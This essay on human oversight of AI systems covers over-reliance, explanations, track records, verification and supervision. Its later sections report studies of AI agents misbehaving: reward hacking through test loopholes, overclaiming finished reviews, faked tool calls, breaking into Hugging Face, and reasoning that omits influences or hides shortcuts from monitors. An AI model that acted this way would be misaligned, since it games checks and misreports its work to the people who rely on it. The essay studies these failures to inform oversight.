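Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduce over-reliance under some conditions. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* describes five studies in which a total of 731 people worked with a simulated AI, mostly to solve mazes. The researchers expected people to weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against what they stood to gain. Consistent with this, how often people followed wrong advice depended on the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money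 at stake. Explanations helped most when the maze was hard to solve unaided and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Neither showing people the AI's explanations nor showing them its confidence made a significant difference. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the person was better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

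Recent papers are consistent with these findings. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, from November 2026, cites a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved performance, but adding explanations to the AI's predictions did not improve it further. It also reports that people's reliance depends more on whether they can check a claim independently than on whether they get an explanation. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which studies delegation in question answering, notes that people who see explanations sometimes defer blindly.

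There are exceptions. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites an experiment in which causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI was wrong. It adds that people are more likely to question an AI's decision when its visual and written explanations conflict. But *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites evidence that disagreement makes people rely less on advice whether or not the advice is correct, so conflicting explanations may make people more suspicious without helping them recognise errors.

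An explanation that only makes people more willing to agree with an AI will still improve their results when the AI is usually right and they keep overruling it. In the vehicle experiments, people became more accurate by accepting correct advice that they would otherwise have rejected. *AI, Take the Wheel* also cites a review which found that people more often rely on AI too little than too much.

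### Cheap checks and reasons to check

Much of this would make sense if information helped people catch a machine's errors when it reduced the effort needed to spot them, and otherwise mainly made people more willing to agree with the machine.

The maze studies fit this well, as do the studies of apartments and reviews, where people got more to read but no quick way to see that an answer was wrong. A label such as "somewhat confident" also fits, because it does not point to any particular mistake. It made students more cautious but no better at judging. In the plant, the extra displays made the automation's steps easier to follow, but crews had to look away from the plant to read them, which made deviations there harder to spot.

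The vehicle task is hard to reconcile with the explanation. A missing rain symbol is about as easy to spot as an error can be, and the display saved people several seconds per decision. According to the explanation, they should have caught more wrong advice, but they didn't. They used the charts to confirm good advice faster and seem to have used little of the time they saved to look for bad advice.

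So people also need a reason to check, even when checking takes little effort. The drop in rejections from 76% to 65% when the program became more reliable suggests this, as does the effect of money in the maze studies. The evidence on stakes is mixed. Students in the 2025 vehicle experiment did not ask for more information when more money was at risk, but in an earlier experiment with a similar task and the same kind of incentive, higher stakes made people check more and reject more wrong advice.

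The result may also have another cause. The display made a missing symbol easy to see, but some of the Recommender's mistakes were harmless, so a student who noticed one still had to work out whether it changed the answer. Gegoff and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data whether people skipped the information or read it without understanding it, and they suggest using eye tracking to find out.

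The two possibilities call for different display designs. If people don't look, the display should direct their attention to the few cases most likely to be wrong. If they look but cannot judge what a mistake means, it should show how the answer would change under different conditions. For the example mission, it could show that vehicle 2 would be the better choice if rain delayed vehicle 1 by more than six minutes.

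### From advice to delegation

Most of these experiments tested how people take advice. Participants had to respond to every recommendation, so they at least glanced at the screen, and they often learned straight afterwards whether they had chosen correctly. An operator who has left a machine to work alone isn't prompted to check it and may not hear about a mistake for weeks. If participants missed a third of the wrong recommendations even when they had to answer each one, operators who are free to look away will probably miss more.

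According to Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, earlier experiments with the vehicle task found that transparency did not make up for the accuracy people lost when they had a second task or were under severe time pressure. Operators most want to delegate under these conditions.

An explanation also usually accompanies something the machine has produced, so when the image program misses the walker, there is no flag to explain.

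## Track records and result checks in place of understanding

An operator who gains little from reading a machine's reasons could look at its results instead, as doctors do with medicines. Because patients improved, doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they prescribe lithium to steady moods although nobody is yet sure why it works.

Several philosophers have used such cases to argue that reliability can replace understanding. The argument has four steps:

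1. People reasonably rely on drugs, and on one another, without being able to inspect the workings of either.
2. Tested performance is what makes this reasonable.
3. Testers can measure an opaque system's performance just as they measure a drug's.
4. So an operator may delegate to an opaque system that has done well in tests.

If the argument is sound, the search operator doesn't need to know how the image network recognises people, only how often it finds them.

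### The comparison with medicine

The philosopher Alex John London set out a well-known version of this argument in 2019. According to *“Just” accuracy?* (2022), London holds that doctors often cannot say why a treatment works, and that "decisions that are atheoretic, associationist, and opaque are commonplace in medicine". On this view, demonstrated accuracy matters most in a medical AI system.

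The history of medicine gives the argument some support. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy, on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although their developers usually had a plausible account of why they should work. Good test results are often better evidence than a good but untested explanation, even when no one can explain the results.

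Human experts are opaque too. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* points out that intensive care doctors decide whom to admit partly by intuition, and that nobody expects them to explain their decisions as fully as critics expect AI to. Zerilli and colleagues, cited in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021), argue that no one can effectively inspect human decisions, and they see no reason to hold machines to a higher standard of transparency.

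A track record is a weaker reason to trust a learned system than to trust aspirin, though. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021), a reply to Durán and Jongsma, notes that aspirin always works in the same way, whereas many algorithms change as they take in new information. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, quotes a related objection that researchers often expect drug trial results to hold in ordinary practice, whereas a learned model can do much worse even in another hospital in the same city.

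People also need less testing than networks. A rescue volunteer who had seen only photographs of walkers in orange jackets would still recognise a walker in grey. We can assume this without a test because the volunteer sees the world much as we do, but we cannot safely assume it of the image network.

Operators who took the comparison with drugs seriously would also accept the restrictions placed on drugs. Regulators approve a drug for particular illnesses and doses, and doctors keep reporting side effects after approval. By that standard, a network tested over summer grassland would be approved only for summer grassland, and flying it over snow would be an experiment.

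### What counts as reliability

Durán and Jongsma defend computational reliabilism, the theory that a doctor is justified in believing an algorithm's result if the algorithm gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence of its reliability comes from outside the algorithm. Developers can compare its outputs with known answers, test whether they hold when the model is changed, look at its past successes and failures, and ask experts to judge it. For the search network, this would mean testing it on labelled photographs, varying the light, reviewing earlier searches and consulting experienced rescuers.

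Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency only moves the problem. If a second program explains the first, the doctor needs a reason to believe the second, which may be just as hard to follow. This is a good objection to explanations that a separate program adds afterwards, but it does not apply to a model simple enough for a person to work through, such as the three-point score for a heat camera. Véliz and colleagues also point to an apparent inconsistency, because Durán and Jongsma elsewhere call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability.

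Seeing how a system works can also mislead. *Beyond transparency* (2025), a restatement of the theory, uses the example of an algorithm that classifies suspects as criminals. Someone who could follow its inner workings might accept its verdict, even though they would find it unreliable if they examined how it was built and tested.

Some of the proposed evidence is much stronger than the rest. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) describes a version of the theory that counts as evidence the social processes that lead communities to accept a system. But people can accept a system for years because each assumes somebody else has tested it. Officials in Washington, D.C., used one risk assessment system for 14 years before anyone successfully challenged it in court. The AI Now Institute, a research group, blamed a long-held assumption that someone had rigorously validated the system.

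Even good evidence that an algorithm is reliable justifies only believing its results, not acting on them. Durán and Jongsma imagine an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups could trust the algorithm completely and be putting safety first. Durán and Jongsma therefore want people to deliberate before acting on a result. This seriously limits delegation, because a machine that works alone acts on its results without that deliberation.

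Véliz and colleagues add that a system's recommendation may already include the value judgment. If an opaque algorithm recommends chemotherapy, the patient cannot tell whether it gave more weight to a longer life or to less pain. *“Just” accuracy?* also objects that a hospital distributing scarce treatment owes patients a fair procedure as well as an accurate prediction.

### Running a system without seeing inside it

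In *Trust in AI*, Shen (2022) makes the strongest claim for testing by arguing that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. He begins with a "trust contract", which specifies the tasks a system should do, the kind of data it will receive and what counts as success. He then asks how likely the system is to fulfil this contract, given the evidence about its behaviour.

Shen then distinguishes levels of access to a model. People may not know it exists, may see a few of its inputs and outputs, may be able to run it whenever they like, or may also be able to see how it works. Since trust concerns only behaviour, anyone who can run the model on any task and any data can gather the evidence they need without looking inside. Looking inside is not enough for complicated systems, because even programmers who can read every line of a large program must run it to find its faults.

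The argument depends heavily on the words "any data". The search operator can run the network on every photograph that exists, but not on those that will be taken in next week's mist. Shen accepts that testing may take enormous effort in practice, and that interpretability can reveal faults with little or no new data. In one case he cites, researchers found that a network recognised chocolate sauce by the spoons in the pictures, and from that alone they could predict that it would miss sauce in pictures without a spoon.

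Shen also treats an AI system as a function that always returns the same output for the same input. This assumption fits an image program better than an AI agent. An agent's inputs include web pages, files and messages that change between runs, so its user can rarely repeat a run exactly.

### How much a clean record shows

Suppose a system has completed *n* test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set this chance to 5%:

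(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. With 95% confidence, the failure rate is below about three divided by the number of clean runs.

The table applies this to an agent that does 200 tasks a day.

| Clean test runs | Failure rate is below | Failures the record cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6 a day |
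| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 4 a week |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | About 1 every 17 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 1 every 50 days |

An agent's true failure rate may be much lower than the upper limit its tests establish. A thousand runs without a failure are plenty for an agent that sorts holiday photographs, but not for one that could delete a company's only copy of its accounts.

The bound also assumes that the tests resemble the work. If only 20 of the 1,000 runs took place in mist, the clean record is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14% in those conditions. Developers can also replace a system before anyone finishes testing it. At 1,000 runs a day, 30,000 runs take a month. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, note that when developers retrain a system every few weeks or months, a new version can make the old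 one obsolete before anyone has fully reviewed it. Some of the old record probably carries over to the new version, but how much would have to be tested.

### Records that stop applying

A record can become misleading even if the system never changes. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that judges how serious a patient's cancer is. It has learned that people in one postal district, which contains a toxic factory, tend to have severe forms. If the factory closes five years later, the algorithm may then overestimate how serious their cancers are, and some patients may have operations they don't need. The error would be hard to notice, because once a surgeon has removed a tumour, nobody can observe whether it would have caused harm. They conclude that only randomised trials could reveal the overtreatment.

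Reliability also varies from place to place. Durán and Jongsma mention that Watson for Oncology, a program that advises on cancer treatment, was not equally reliable at a cancer centre in New York and a hospital in Copenhagen.

An average can also hide differences between tasks. Suppose an agent has made 900 small edits to a company's software, 99% of which worked, and has moved 100 databases to new servers, 60% of which worked. Its overall success rate is 95%, but a manager who relies on that figure to hand over another database faces a 40% chance of failure. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents could inflate their reputations by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. They suggest replacing a single score with separate credentials for separate skills.

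Copies of one system also share its faults. If three people independently check a photograph and each misses a walker 5% of the time, all three will miss one in only 1 case in 8,000. Three copies of a network with the same 5% miss rate, given the same photograph, will all miss the walker in 1 case in 20. Copies build up a record quickly, because a thousand of them can complete a thousand runs in an hour, but any fault the tests missed is then present in every copy. Tomašev and colleagues likewise warn that, in delegation, too little variety among agents makes failures more likely to coincide and spread.

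These difficulties do not refute the reliability argument, because a defender can answer each one by asking for more tests, in more places and more often. But establishing reliability then takes a lot of work, and operators may find that understanding part of the system is an easier way to learn where its track record stops applying.

### Whether an interpretable model would do as well

The reliability argument is most persuasive when the only accurate system available is opaque. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Hamilton Mann gives the usual reason to expect accurate systems to be opaque. Using few features makes a simple model easy to understand, but it also leaves out information that a complex model can use.

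The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), which urges people to use interpretable models for important decisions. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The company keeps its formula secret. Rudin presents three short rules that predict new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, using only age, sex and number of previous offences. She argues that when data consist of meaningful facts like these, many models usually do about equally well, and some are likely to be simple.

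Readable models also reveal faults that accuracy tests can miss. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that estimated the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. The prediction was correct for the hospitals in the data because they sent these patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the network to decide whom to send home would have denied asthma patients the care that kept them alive. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and change the weight given to asthma. Defenders of testing could rightly reply that the hospital should have tested the decision to send patients home rather than the prediction, but someone would first have had to notice that the two differed.

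Shen replies to Rudin that interpretable models have not matched the best results on many important tasks. If an opaque model clearly does better at a task, he considers it more trustworthy. Some writers go further and call a preference for interpretable medical systems a "lethal prejudice", arguing that less accurate systems lead to more deaths. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* answers that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems, which gives designers a reason to build them, since an accurate system helps nobody if doctors won't use it.

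An interpretable system could give patients more correct answers than a more accurate opaque one if more doctors use it. Suppose doctors alone are right 85% of the time. If an opaque system is right 95% of the time but only half of doctors use it, patients get a correct answer in 90% of cases. If an interpretable system is right 92% of the time and nine in ten doctors use it, patients get a correct answer in about 91% of cases. The interpretable system's advantage would disappear if doctors came to accept the opaque one.

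Rudin's argument is strongest for tabular data about people, such as court and hospital records. For images, she points to networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples. A search network of this kind could show the operator that it had flagged a tent because part of the tent resembled a stored example of an orange sleeve.

Rudin's claim remains largely unproven for the large language models behind AI agents. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, an April 2026 survey, found that researchers had tested most interpretable designs only at small or moderate sizes. Larger versions need more memory and are harder to train stably, and researchers don't yet know when these designs reduce performance. Work continues, for example in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). For now, someone who wants an agent to write software or plan a journey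 can rarely choose an interpretable model that does the job equally well.

### The case from practical judgment

Wood and Rebera, by contrast, hold that people should not use an opaque system unless it clearly improves results or saves effort, because opaque systems are harder to predict and control. They write mainly about military commanders but apply the argument to other fields.

The state of the person in charge can overturn the default. Wood and Rebera describe judgment as a limited resource that tiredness, stress and too many decisions use up. In their example, a commander is coping with an enemy build-up but expects to be overwhelmed if the enemy opens another front. Her subordinates and superiors are just as busy, and simpler systems with predictable rules cannot take over enough of the work. She may then hand some tasks, such as intercepting incoming missiles, to an opaque system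 to save her judgment for decisions that need it more. She should also limit where and for how long the system operates, and the less she understands it, the tighter those limits should be.

Test results don't account for the commander's circumstances. A system with a 2% failure rate may be a bad choice for a rested commander with capable staff but a good one for the same commander after 30 hours awake. Wood and Rebera also think operators can get to know an opaque system through experience, much as a skilled handler knows an animal and notices small signs that something is wrong.

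Their proposal is hard to apply, however, because the commander must assess how much judgment she has left when she is least able to do so. Wood and Rebera reply that this takes honesty and self-knowledge, and that superiors should keep opaque systems away from people who lack them, but they offer no way to measure either. Familiarity can also mislead, because the search operator never sees the walkers that the network missed, whereas a handler sees the animal's mistakes. Even when a system's rules are predictable, the operator may be unable to follow them, as happened to the pilots of the 737 MAX.

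Wood and Rebera's position is closer to the reliability argument than it first appears. They would accept an opaque system that clearly improves results, and tests are the main way to show that it does. The disagreement is mostly about the burden of proof. Wood and Rebera place it on those who favor using the system, so an operator with no evidence either way should do without it.

### When to stop supervising

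If a machine has a better record than its supervisor, the supervisor may add more errors than they remove. Suppose a machine makes 20 errors in 1,000 decisions. Its supervisor corrects 30% of them, but also overrules 1% of its correct decisions. That removes 6 errors and adds about 10, so the total rises from 20 to 24. With a machine that makes 100 errors, the same supervisor would remove 30 and add 9, and the total would fall to 79.

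In general, if the machine's error rate is *e*, the supervisor catches a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overrules a share *f* of its correct decisions, supervision reduces errors only when

*e* · *c* > (1 − *e*) · *f*

With the figures above, the break-even point is an error rate of about 3.2%. Below that, the machine does better alone. But supervising the better machine is still worthwhile if each error the supervisor catches would have done five times as much harm as each one the supervisor adds. In that case, supervision prevents 30 units of harm and causes about 10.

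The catch rate also depends on the machine. People check less when a machine is usually right, so the most troublesome machines are those good enough to make supervisors inattentive but not good enough to leave alone. Asking supervisors to concentrate harder is unlikely to help for long. One solution is to keep the decision with a person until the machine makes far fewer errors than an expert, and then to stop supervising it, just as drivers don't supervise an automatic gearbox.

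Managers can also divide the task. At some airports, automatic gates check passports while officers look for smuggled goods. Neither has to watch the other, and the officers' work keeps them alert and practiced. It is also easier to find a machine that is better than any person at checking passports than one that is better at all of border control. But the division works only if the gates are reliable enough to run unwatched, and somebody has to check their results to establish that.

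### Results that are cheap to check

A track record is a list of past results that somebody has checked. Verification applies the same check to the current result, so the operator does not need to know how the machine produced it or how often the machine has been wrong before.

Some results are much easier to check than to produce. To find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, a person might divide it by each prime number in turn and would succeed at the twenty-third, 83. Someone who receives the answer, 83 × 97, can confirm it with one multiplication, whether it came from a mathematician, a neural network or a lucky guess.

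Computer-checked proofs work in a similar way. The author writes every step in a formal language, and a checking program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. Finding the proof may take years, but checking it is mechanical. Someone who relies on the proof only has to trust the checker, which can be a small program that many experts have examined, and make sure that the formal statement means what it should. If a bank wants proof that its software never sends the same payment twice, a valid proof that it never does so within the same second doesn't rule out a duplicate sent later.

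Programmers can check software with a test suite, a collection of inputs paired with the outputs the program should give. A computer can run thousands of these tests in minutes. Unlike a proof, the tests cover only the cases that somebody included.

A result can therefore pass its tests and still defeat their purpose. Suppose the user who wants duplicates removed from the customer files writes a test that fails if two entries share an email address. An agent could pass it by deleting both copies of every duplicate, or by merging the entries of a married couple who share an address. The user can add a test that every customer with an order still has an entry, but that won't detect the loss of customers who haven't ordered yet. Tomašev and colleagues describe the general problem as reward hacking, in which a system scores well by exploiting loopholes in its stated objective. An agent that repeatedly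 tries to pass a test is more likely to find such a loophole than one that never sees the test. An agent may also report success before it has finished the work, so the user should run the tests rather than rely on the report.

### Results that are expensive to check

It is easier to check what an agent included in a literature review than what it left out. If a review cites 120 papers and each takes five minutes to check, a reader can find out in ten hours whether they all exist and support the claims. To find out whether the agent missed an important paper, the reader would have to search the literature again, which is most of the work the agent was supposed to save.

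Strategies are even harder to check by their results. A chain of shops that follows an agent's advice to expand into a new city may wait three years for the result. By then a recession or a rival's collapse may have affected the result more than the advice did, and nobody can see what would have happened if the chain had stayed out.

Whether delegation is worthwhile depends largely on how long the result takes to check. Suppose a task would take the operator four hours. Giving instructions takes 15 minutes and checking the result takes 30. The agent succeeds 70% of the time, and otherwise the operator does the task by hand. The operator then spends an average of 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.95 hours, about half the original time. If checking takes three hours, the average rises to 4.45 hours, and working alone would be faster. A more capable agent wouldn't help much. Even if it never failed,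 an operator who still checked everything would spend 3.25 hours.

Checking a random sample takes less time. If the agent has changed 1,200 customer entries and each takes two minutes to check, checking them all takes 40 hours. Checking 60 at random takes two hours, and if the user finds no mistakes, the 3/*n* bound implies that at most about 5% of the changes are wrong, which may be good enough for a mailing list.

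Sampling fails when the important errors are rare. Suppose the search network discards about 9,800 of 10,000 frames, and the operator looks through 300 of the discarded ones without finding anyone. The sample implies that at most about 1% of the discarded frames, or 98, show a person. But the walker appears in only ten frames, so the network could have missed the walker in all of them.

Explanations can make results easier to check. Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that explanations improve people's decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. If an agent concludes that a contract allows early cancellation, the user can check this in a minute with a quotation of the relevant clause, but not with a paragraph about how the agent weighed the wording. Even after reading the clause, the user might not know that a later amendment had removed it.

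*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues, more optimistically, that even an approximate explanation can help users understand how a system behaves and make doctors and AI more accurate together. That may happen in particular cases, but Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found no significant benefit from explanations on average.

### Delegating only what someone can verify

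Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition", a rule under which an operator or agent delegates a task only if someone can check the outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complicated to check, the delegator splits the task into smaller parts until each one can be checked with an available method, such as a proof or an automated test.

The delegator can inspect a result directly or pay an independent auditor to check it. A cryptographic proof can show that a particular program ran correctly on particular data without revealing the data. Several agents can also judge the result, with a reward for those who agree with the majority.

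The last two methods have weaknesses. A cryptographic proof could confirm that the image network gave a frame a score of 0.2, but not that the frame was empty. Agreement among a majority of agents is poor evidence if they are copies of one model, because they are likely to make the same mistakes. Auditors are more independent but cost more, and they need skills that people can lose when machines do the work.

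Splitting up a task can also leave the most important part unchecked. An agent could divide the expansion plan into rents, wages, local competitors and delivery routes, and an auditor could confirm every figure. The decision to expand would still depend on how to weigh the figures, which no test could settle. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that people may disagree about subjective work and discover errors long after accepting it. They propose arbitration, with the agent's side putting up a deposit that it can lose. This compensates the client for some failures but doesn't make them easier to detect.

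Their framework is a proposal, and they report no experiment testing it. They acknowledge that for short, routine and unimportant tasks, the contracts and checks could take more effort than the task is worth, so they would let the delegator skip most of the procedure.

Without a good way to check results, the track record for work such as the expansion plan is unreliable too. If nobody can tell whether an agent's last 50 strategies were good, the operator has no success rate to rely on for the next one. The operator can treat the strategy as advice and make the final decision, but then has to judge the strategy largely by the reasons the agent gives.

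## Whether a machine's account of itself can be relied on

Operators also depend on a machine's own account for tasks much smaller than the expansion plan. Someone who delegates a job and turns to other work learns about it mainly from what the machine produces, such as the reasoning it wrote along the way, its final report or a request for help. Reading these takes far less time than watching the work, but they can safely replace some of the watching only if they are accurate or the operator knows how they tend to be wrong.

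### Reasoning written before the answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it calculates a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far, using the same general kind of arithmetic as the image network. Developers have trained many recent models to write out their working, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer.

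Writing out the working helps because each token the model writes becomes input to the next calculation. Given 47 × 36, a model can write that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282, and then it only has to add two numbers that are already in the text. If it wrote 292 by mistake, the answer would probably be wrong too. The text is therefore part of how the model reaches its answer, unlike an explanation that a separate program adds afterwards.

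But each token takes a great deal of arithmetic, none of which appears in the text. That arithmetic can make one answer likely before the model has written any reasoning. Suppose the files for the expansion plan include an email in which the managing director says she favours the new city. The model's calculations include the email, so it can tip the recommendation towards expansion while the written reasoning deals only with rents and wages.

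To test for such omissions, researchers give a model a question with a misleading hint, pick out the cases where the hint swayed the answer, and check whether the model's text mentions the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports 10,506 cases of swayed answers from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

| Where the text mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
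| In the reasoning only | 55.4% |
| In the answer only | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

The reasoning mentioned the hint in about 88% of cases, and the answer mentioned it in about 33%. A user who read only the answers would have missed the hint's influence about two times out of three. The 88% figure may overstate how often the reasoning acknowledged that influence, because the study searched for keywords from the hint and would have counted reasoning that brought up the hint only to dismiss it.

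Any particular model may differ greatly from these averages. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that the rate of acknowledgement varied widely between model families. In every family, models acknowledged hints that relied on social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule. The managing director's email would be social pressure, so the model's reasoning might well leave it out.

### A penalty that fell on the reasoning

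When written reasoning reveals bad behaviour, developers may be tempted to train the model not to write such things. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google did this by accident, because a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related words appeared, dropped by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have seen the drop and thought the model was improving.

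Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that the run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common during training. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in the first run.

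If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start of the run, it would take 126 at the end. The number it mentioned in its reasoning would fall from about 89 to 80, while the number it took silently would rise from 11 to 46. A developer who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would record a 10% improvement, even though the model was taking 26% more shortcuts overall.

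One small run isn't enough to estimate the size of the effect elsewhere, but the comparison run makes its direction credible. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Operators can't tell from the text whether a developer has followed that policy, because the reasoning looks the same whether the model behaved well or training taught it to leave out its misbehaviour.

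### What written reasoning can still reveal

An operator can learn a lot from an agent's reasoning even when it is incomplete. Suppose an agent takes a shortcut in 20 of every 100 tasks and never mentions one it didn't take. If 11.2% of shortcuts go unmentioned, as at the start of Google's run, the reasoning will mention no shortcut in about 82 tasks, and about two of those will contain one. The chance of a shortcut, given that none is mentioned, is then under 3%, down from 20%. If 36.4% go unmentioned, as at the end of the run, the chance falls only to about 8%.

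The operator need not do all the reading. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute, developers typically have one AI system monitor another by reviewing its actions and reasoning text. An operator could then look only at the cases the monitor flags.

There are two main reasons to take a model's written reasoning seriously. The first is that models have difficulty controlling what they write in it, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026), so they cannot easily hide that a topic mattered by leaving it out. The second is that some problems are too hard for a model to solve without writing anything down, so the text has to contain some of the work of solving them.

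A model's written reasoning is becoming a weaker check on its account of itself, because models can do more without writing out their steps and have more control over what they write. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives results from AISI's tests on mathematics problems. Without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still found this hard to keep up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

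Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind those tests, that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports a similar trend and identifies some causes. Models can do more without written steps if they predict text better or have certain changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, can give it more control over what its reasoning contains. Training on text that other models wrote can have the same effect. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect but expects written reasoning to become harder to use for monitoring as models improve.

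Developers can also miss such changes if they lack the right test. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its written reasoning than any model current in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test did not yet exist.

If these findings hold generally, written reasoning is most informative about long, difficult tasks that a model cannot do in a single step, and least informative about small choices, such as which of two duplicate customer entries to delete. An agent that makes 1,200 such choices could get all of them wrong for a reason that never appears in its written reasoning.

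### Reports of finished work

An agent's final report is shorter than its reasoning and is often all its user reads. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether such reports accurately described how much work the agent did. They gave 12 models five review jobs, including vetting a collection of mathematical proofs, auditing a billing service for security flaws and deciding whether payments software was ready to ship. All the jobs were feasible, and each set of files was small enough for every model to take in at once. The researchers instructed the agent to report how it had scoped its review.

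Each model did each job 20 times, except for one model that refused three of the jobs, for a total of 1,140 runs. The researchers compared every report with the log of what the agent had done. They leniently counted a file as read if even one line found only in that file had reached the model. Agents still left at least one file completely unread in 774 runs, or 67.9%.

| What the report conveyed in the 774 incomplete runs | Runs | Share |
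|---|---|---|
| A false claim of a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| Nothing about the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| That the review was incomplete | 152 | 19.6% |

The reports were misleading in about 80% of incomplete runs. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no better. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it.

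Only 366 runs covered every file. Even if the reports from all of those runs claimed a complete review, the 409 false claims would outnumber the true ones. In this study, a claim of complete review was therefore more likely to be false than true.

Smyth and colleagues had also planted one to four defects in each set of files to measure how many the agents missed. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that disclosed a gap missed more, 76.8%, but their users knew that the remaining files still needed review.

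Dividing the work among several agents did not solve the problem. In another 1,200 runs with six of the models, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents, additional agents that take on parts of a job. Agents that had to use subagents covered every file more often. But when their reviews were still incomplete, they failed to disclose this in 83% to 100% of their reports, depending on the model.

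A likely cause is that training rewards work that looks finished. If a grader sees only a convincing report, an agent that discloses a gap may score lower than one that doesn't. Smyth and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they mention that OpenAI had tried to reduce false claims by training an earlier model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released later, gave misleading reports in 93.6% of incomplete runs.

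The rates should not be applied to other work. The researchers used only five jobs, and made them demanding because smaller sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it, and companies have since released newer models. Still, the problem occurs outside the laboratory. Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reporting made up about 23% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour.

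A user can easily check an agent's claim that it reviewed a set of files without relying on the agent. The software that runs the agent can log every file it opens, and a short script can compare that log with the list of files the agent was supposed to review. If the agent never opened three of 200 files, the user reads those three names instead of rereading all 200 files.

The log shows only that the agent opened a file, though. Agents that had read all the evidence for a planted defect reported it 83.2% of the time, so they failed to report about one in six. The agent must also be unable to alter the log. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

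### Turning confidence into a rule for asking

An operator could leave a machine alone for longer if it reliably prompted them for help when it was likely to be wrong. Most learned systems can attach a confidence figure to their outputs, but the figure may be very inaccurate, and the students who saw confidence labels in the vehicle task made no better decisions overall. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns such figures into a rule for when to act and when to prompt the operator, with a known error rate even if the figures are inaccurate.

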